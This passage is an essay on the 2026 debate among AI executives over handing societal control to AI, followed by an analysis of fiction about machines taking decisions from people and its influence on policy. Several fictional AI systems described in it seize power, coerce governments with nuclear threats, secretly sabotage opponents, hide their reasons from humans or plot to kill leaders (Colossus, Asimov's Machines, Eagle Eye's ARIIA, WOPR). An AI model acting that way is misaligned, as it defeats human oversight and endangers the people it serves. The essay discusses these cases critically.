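Executives at rival companies objected to the idea of a handover to AI without naming Anthropic. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," wrote Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), published in Newsweek, reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" and said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

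Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the expectation that AI will take control a "silent consensus". He said in a lecture that people share it because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus”* (2026).

Amodei replied on the day of the Axios report that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that a society should not give up its legitimacy or self-determination to become more efficient or more secure. He opposed letting AI govern, but thought it could be desirable for AI to complete some tasks from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He wrote that this "will save a lot of lives" (quoted in Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

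Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post didn't address his earlier remarks.

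The two sides seem closer than they appear in the headlines. Both say people should stay in charge of society, and both sell software that does more and more work without human involvement. All these executives also have a commercial interest in how the public sees their companies.

Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task works well for driving a car. It works less well for assigning the last monitored bed. Software could do this from start to finish, but the assignment also settles a conflict between two people who need the bed. Altman's call for human agency doesn't resolve that case either, since a doctor can keep the final say over the bed while an engineer's cut-off determines which patients she considers.

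## How does fiction portray people who hand such decisions to machines?

Writers imagined handing authority to machines decades before AI executives argued about it. Many of the best-known stories are about nuclear weapons, and their characters usually give up authority deliberately, for a reason that seems good at the time.

### Removing the people who hesitate

*WarGames* (1983), directed by John Badham, opens with a surprise drill in which American missile crews believe the launch order is real. In one control centre, an officer wants to speak to someone by phone before he kills 20 million people, and his deputy points a gun at him. In the drill, 22% of all crews fail to launch. John McKittrick, an engineer, proposes to "take the men out of the loop", and the military hands control of the missiles to WOPR, a computer that constantly simulates nuclear war.

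McKittrick has a point. The crews don't know why the order came, so they would presumably refuse a justified order about as often as a mistaken one. Like Brandt's overrides, their refusals don't depend on whether the instruction was right. If crews were mistakenly ordered to launch 1,000 missiles, they would still launch about 780.

A teenage hacker, David Lightman, then connects to WOPR by phone, takes it for a games company's computer and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. WOPR doesn't distinguish the game from reality, and the screens at the air defence headquarters fill with Soviet missiles. Lightman and WOPR's designer persuade the officers to wait until they know whether anything has exploded. Staff at three bases that should have been destroyed report that they are unharmed. Like good reviewers, the officers have looked for evidence that didn't come from the suspect machine.

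But WOPR keeps playing and tries to find the launch codes by itself. With the control centres empty, the officers can't phone anyone to stop them turning the keys. The crews were useful because other people could still have reached them after discovering that an order was wrong. They were bad at judging orders themselves, despite what their refusals suggested.

The computer learns from noughts and crosses that some games have no winner, and gives up. The ending is satisfying, but the computer corrects the error only after the people have failed to stop it.

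### Procedures that nobody can stop

The novel *Fail-Safe*, by Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler, came out on 22 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. In the story, American bombers fly to waiting points after radar detects an unknown aircraft, which turns out to be an off-course airliner. An electronic fault then sends an attack code to six of them. Their commander, Colonel Grady, tries to check the order by radio, but the Soviets are jamming the signal. He concludes that the code and the jamming together can only mean war.

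Grady's reasoning isn't foolish, and he does look for confirmation, but his procedure lets him treat silence as a reason to continue. Later the President tells him by radio that there is no war. Grady has been trained to treat a late recall as a Soviet trick, so a rule meant to protect the bomber from an enemy imitating the President also prevents the real President from recalling it. Grady's plane destroys Moscow, and the President has New York bombed to persuade the Soviets not to retaliate.

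Grady refuses to believe a true correction. He is as steadfast as Stanislav Petrov, whom people often praise for refusing to believe a false warning. A Soviet commander in the novel also rejects good advice. An American general tells him to ignore one of the planes because it carries only decoys, but he doesn't trust the general and attacks it, which helps the armed bombers get through.

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), a person makes the first mistake. A deranged American general, Jack D. Ripper, sends bombers to attack the Soviet Union under a plan that lets a lower-level commander retaliate if an enemy has killed the national leadership. The planners wanted to ensure a response to a surprise attack, but they also gave Ripper the power to start a war. Keeping a human in the loop doesn't help if that person's judgment is unsound.

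The Soviets, meanwhile, have built a doomsday machine that will destroy life on Earth if anyone attacks them. They made it impossible to switch off because an enemy might hope that a person would hesitate. Taking the decision away from their leader makes the threat more convincing to an attacker who thinks there is, say, a 30% chance that the leader would hold back. But the threat deters only people who know about it, and the Soviets haven't announced the machine yet. The crew of one bomber never receives the recall order because their radio is damaged.

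The Soviet Union later built a system, called Perimeter, to ensure retaliation after a strike on its leaders. According to most later accounts, its designers left the final decision to officers in a bunker, so in this respect they were more cautious than their fictional counterparts.

### Giving control away

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives a computer control of its nuclear weapons and seals it inside the Rocky Mountains with its own reactor. The President calls it "the perfect defense system". In D. F. Jones's 1966 novel, which the film adapts, the President is glad to be rid of the burden.

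Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, both computers launch missiles, and the governments restore it. From then on, people still carry out the computers' decisions, but under threat. They reconnect cables, retarget missiles and kill a Soviet scientist.

The designers made Colossus impossible to attack because they expected the attackers to be Soviet. As in *Fail-Safe*, the protection against an enemy also blocks the owner. The Colossus film is less convincing about how people hand over authority in practice. Its President hands over everything in one day, whereas Utah is giving prescribing software more authority in stages, and a hospital might not notice that a triage score has become the real decision.

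In Isaac Asimov's short story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), set in 2052, people have handed the running of the world's economy to four computers called the Machines. Stephen Byerley, the world's elected co-ordinator, notices small failures, such as too much steel and a canal behind schedule. He suspects that opponents of the Machines are disobeying the Machines' instructions. Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, tells him that the Machines are causing the failures deliberately, to weaken their opponents and protect their own ability to look after humanity.

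She also explains that disobedience doesn't matter because the Machines treat each manager's habit of departing from their advice as more data. Suppose a Machine calculates that a factory should make 90 tonnes of steel, and its manager always cuts the recommended amount by 10%. The Machine recommends 100 tonnes, so the factory still makes 90, and the manager has no influence on the result even though he overrides every recommendation.

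An override rate of 100% would normally seem to prove that humans are in control. Real decision aids don't usually adjust their advice to offset how users will respond to it, but a developer could unintentionally produce a mild version of this effect. If doctors habitually discount an aid's risk estimates and the developer retrains it to improve the final decisions, the aid might learn to exaggerate the risks.

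Byerley is horrified that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never had one, because economic forces and the need to survive had always determined its future. This is a better argument for handing over control than most fictional computers offer, but people could at least try to understand those forces and argue publicly about what to do, while the Machines hide their reasons because they expect people to object.

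In Isaac Asimov's "The Machine That Won the War" (1961), leaders only appear to hand their decisions to a machine. Three of them celebrate a victory that everybody credits to the giant computer Multivac. Then the chief programmer admits that he altered the data going in because he didn't trust the data. A colleague admits that he altered the results because the computer was short of spare parts and working badly. The man in charge had distrusted the reports he received and made the final decisions by tossing a coin. Anyone studying the official procedure would have thought the machine was in control, but its output had no effect on the decisions.

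### Arguing with the number

Some later films are about how people respond to an estimate. In *I, Robot* (2004), the detective Del Spooner hates robots because one saved him instead of a 12-year-old girl. After a crash left two cars sinking in a river, the robot calculated that he had a 45% chance of survival and she had an 11% chance. He shouted at it to save her, but it didn't, and she drowned. Spooner says that 11% was enough, and that a human being would have known that.

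If the robot's numbers were right and every life counts the same, it made the correct choice. In 100 such accidents, trying to save Spooner would save 45 lives, and trying to save the girl would save 11. The choice is the same if we count years of life. If she had 70 years ahead of her and he had 45, trying to save her would gain about 8 years on average, and trying to save him about 20. Someone who preferred to save the girl at these odds would have to value her life about four times as highly as his.

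Spooner was a conscious adult who didn't want to be rescued first, and that is a better argument than the one about 11%. A surgeon would have to respect a refusal like that. The robot's calculation left out his refusal, and better survival estimates wouldn't have corrected the omission. The film soon drops the question, since its main plot is about a central computer seizing power to protect humanity from itself.

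In *Eye in the Sky* (2015), people shape a risk estimate to support the decision they want. Colonel Katherine Powell wants a drone to destroy a house in Nairobi where militants are preparing two suicide bombers, but a girl called Alia is selling bread outside. Powell presses her risk-assessment officer to find a way to report a 45% chance that the strike will kill a civilian. He moves the aiming point, which is a legitimate way to reduce the danger, and puts Alia's risk of death at 45% to 65%. Powell has him confirm only the lower figure and reports it to her superiors, who approve the strike. Alia dies.

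Powell has already made up her mind in this scene and needs a number that will let other people agree with her, so nobody is obeying a machine. The number matters mostly because 45% makes Alia's death sound less likely than not. Suppose the bombers had an even chance of reaching a crowd and killing 20 people, which is 10 deaths on average. Someone who only counts deaths would approve the strike whether Alia's risk was 45% or 65%, and someone who thinks it wrong to fire at a house with a child outside would refuse at either figure. The pressure on the officer therefore mainly affects people who want a percentage to settle a moral question for them.

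The film gives a flattering picture of procedure. Ministers, lawyers and officers spend most of its 102 minutes considering one house that they can watch live. Nobody approving 1,000 strikes in a day could spend that long on each one.

At the start of *Eagle Eye* (2008), the President orders the bombing of a suspected terrorist in Balochistan against the advice of both ARIIA, the Pentagon's intelligence computer, and Defense Secretary Callister. The advice proves correct. According to Bitel's review of the film, also titled *Eagle Eye*, what looked like a delivery of weapons turns out to be a coffin, and the bombs fall on a funeral.

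Bitel calls this opening "the film's moral core" and warns that the silliness of the rest makes it easy to forget. The later plot also draws attention away from it. After the strike leads to the deaths of American citizens, ARIIA decides to kill the President and his successors and put Callister in charge, because he took its advice. After the heroes stop it, Callister recommends that nobody build another. His recommendation is understandable after an attempted massacre, but no one seems to ask why the government ignored a correct warning.

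### The doctor who had to choose

Medical fiction has fewer examples. The ship's doctor in *Star Trek: Voyager* is a hologram, a program with a human appearance and full medical duties. In the 1999 episode "Latent Image", he discovers that someone has deleted some of his memories. Eighteen months earlier, he had two patients with the same injury and equal chances of survival, but time to treat only one. He saved Harry Kim, a friend, and Ensign Jetal died. He couldn't stop going over the choice and became unable to work, so Captain Janeway had the memory erased.

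The case is harder than the one in *I, Robot* because the two patients have equal odds, so more accurate software would not help decide which of them to save. A coin toss would have been fair, but Jetal's family could reasonably think it unfair that the Doctor chose his friend. His distress also complicates the objection that a machine can't appreciate what it is doing when it lets someone die, since he breaks down because he appreciates what he did.

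Janeway's repair gets the doctor working again but erases the only full account of why he chose as he did. When he finds out, she at first intends to erase the memory again, then changes her mind and lets him work through it. Similarly, if a hospital deleted the records of its software's most troubling decisions, nobody could learn from them.

The second season of *The Pitt* (2026), a drama set in a Pittsburgh emergency department, is much closer to ordinary practice. Baran Al-Hashimi, a newly arrived senior doctor, promotes an app that listens to consultations and drafts the notes. A colleague notices that the app got the name of a patient's drug wrong. Al-Hashimi answers that the technology is 98% accurate and that doctors must always proofread.

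Her answer is reasonable but incomplete, since it depends on what the 98% refers to. If the app records 98% of individual facts correctly, and a note contains ten facts that matter, about 18% of notes will contain at least one error. Proofreading also uses up some of the time the app is supposed to save. A tired doctor with a full waiting room has the same reason to skip proofreading as the nurse has to skip checking doses that are nearly always right.

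The next doctor to open the chart will see the wrong drug and, relying on that, may prescribe something that reacts badly with the right one. She will make that decision herself. The app doesn't recommend a treatment, and nobody would describe it as taking over.

### Less than 20 minutes

In *A House of Dynamite* (2025), directed by Kathryn Bigelow, the President must decide how to respond to a single missile heading for Chicago, with no intelligent machine involved. It will land in less than 20 minutes. Satellites missed the launch, so nobody can tell him who fired it, and two interceptors fail to stop it. A general urges him to strike America's enemies before they can take advantage, an adviser urges him to wait, and an aide hands him a book of attack options. The film tells the story three times from different places and ends without showing what he decides.

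The President has full formal authority, but he lacks knowledge and time, two of the things that meaningful human control requires. He does know that one missile can't destroy the American submarines, so he could wait and still retaliate. But the countdown to the strike on Chicago makes it feel as if he must decide before the missile lands.

The film-makers used an adviser, Karbler, to help portray how such people behave. According to Netflix Tudum's *Could 'A HOUSE OF DYNAMITE' Really Happen?*, he hardly needed to coach Tracy Letts, who plays the general, but he told Jared Harris how a defence secretary would deal with his office staff.

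The film's numbers caused more argument. A character puts the interceptors' success rate at 61%. In October 2025, Bloomberg reported that the US Missile Defense Agency had objected in an internal memo, saying its interceptors had hit every target in tests for more than a decade. At 61%, two independent interceptors would both miss about 15% of the time, so the film's disaster would be unlucky but not extraordinary. At 90%, both would miss 1% of the time. Tests under planned conditions may not show which rate is closer to how the interceptors would perform in a real attack.

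### How well do the stories match real cases?

Machines that seize power and people who save the world by refusing an order are far more common in fiction than in the documented cases. Petrov's night in 1983 is one of the few real events that resemble the second kind of story, which may be partly why it is so famous. The failures in hospitals, dispatch centres and military headquarters are less dramatic. People approve recommendations as a matter of routine, rely on old data or pass over an alert because most earlier ones were false.

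Several of the works do contain something like these failures, although often in a scene or two before the main plot takes over.

| Work | What goes wrong | A similar real case |
|---|---|---|
| *Fail-Safe* | A crew follows its training after an electronic fault | Patriot crews in 2003, trained to trust software that misidentified friendly aircraft |
| "The Machine That Won the War" | The data going into the computer is unreliable | The outdated database entry for the school in Minab |
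| *Eagle Eye*, opening | Leaders reject a correct warning | Copenhagen dispatchers who passed over correct alerts |
| *Eye in the Sky* | An officer withholds the inconvenient half of an estimate | Commanders who reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence on Iran |
| *The Pitt* | A plausible error enters a document that others will trust | The AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship's cargo |

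The matches are loose. For example, the dispatchers had good reason to doubt most alerts, while the President in *Eagle Eye* had a defence secretary telling him that this one was right.

None of these works follows a reviewer through her four-hundredth approval of the day. *The Pitt* comes closest, but a character has to notice the wrong drug so that the audience will too. Such moments are hard for any dramatist to show, because nobody sees an omission error happen and confirming that a target is a man takes only 20 seconds. The person who entered a building in a database years earlier would not appear in the scene.

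Fiction also makes refusing to follow a machine look safer than it is. The incoming attack in *WarGames* is false, so waiting does no harm. A story in which the same caution let a real attack through would teach a different lesson. In films where people ignore a correct machine, the machine usually turns out to be a villain by the end.

These habits could mislead people about which protections matter. An audience that has learned to fear WOPR may feel reassured when a general says that a person approves every strike, or that the software can't fire a weapon by itself. Both statements could be true of a system that keeps sending people wrong targets. Unplugging the machine, as a fictional hero does, wouldn't have corrected the entry for the school in Minab.

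### Has fiction changed what governments do?

*WarGames* is the clearest example of such fiction influencing policy. Ronald Reagan watched the film in June 1983, described the plot to members of Congress, and asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether anything like it could happen. Within a week they answered that it was technically possible. In September 1984 he signed NSDD-145, the first presidential directive on computer security, which historians of the subject partly credit to the film.

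The film affected policy on hacking through the directive, which dealt with intruders like Lightman, who breaks in over a phone line. The directive did not address McKittrick's decision to replace the missile crews, or the question of who should decide whether to launch.

The idea came partly from Willis Ware, a computer-security expert at the RAND Corporation. He told Lasker and Walter Parkes, while they were writing the script, that even a secure military computer might allow remote access. Specialists already knew about the danger, and the film brought it to the attention of somebody who could order a review. Without the film, the government might still have acted later, as computer break-ins became more common.

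Evidence about the wider public is thinner. In *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter reported a survey experiment on American attitudes to autonomous weapons. People who had seen more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to such weapons. Reminding people of those films before asking their opinion strengthened the link among keen viewers but didn't shift opinion across the whole sample.

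The link with viewing doesn't prove that the films caused the opposition, since people who already worry about armed machines may choose to watch films about them. The reminders are better evidence because the researchers assigned them at random, but a reminder can only bring existing beliefs to mind, so the experiment can't show how years of watching such films affected those beliefs. The experiment was also about weapons that act alone, so it provides little evidence about whether fiction makes people more or less wary of software that advises a commander.

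Armed forces try to use fiction for their own purposes, including publicity. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen support new Hollywood movie 'Eagle Eye'* (2008) reports that the service helped with the production. It quotes the director of the service's entertainment liaison office, Lieutenant Colonel Francisco Hamm, who was pleased that a prominent character, presumably Zoe Perez, the Air Force investigator who helps destroy ARIIA, reflected the service's "core values". The film nevertheless begins with an American bombing of a funeral, so official support doesn't necessarily produce a flattering story.

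Other fiction is written for military planners. The US Marine Corps published three stories about future conflicts in *Science Fiction Futures* (2016). France's defence innovation agency recruited science-fiction writers for a "Red Team" in 2019 to imagine threats that officers might overlook, and kept some of their work secret. In 2023 Britain's Ministry of Defence published *Stories from Tomorrow*, eight stories it had commissioned from P. W. Singer and August Cole, who call the method "useful fiction".

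A story can help explain a failure that seems obvious in a report but is hard to notice on an ordinary working day. A well-written story can also make an unlikely threat seem likely, and an armed force that pays for stories may prefer ones in which its new equipment works. There is little public evidence that officers decide differently after reading such stories, but this wouldn't be hard to test. Half of a class of trainee targeting officers could read a story about a building that had become a school, and the other half a one-page briefing with the same facts. In an exercise a month later, instructors could count how many in each group checked the date on the satellite image.
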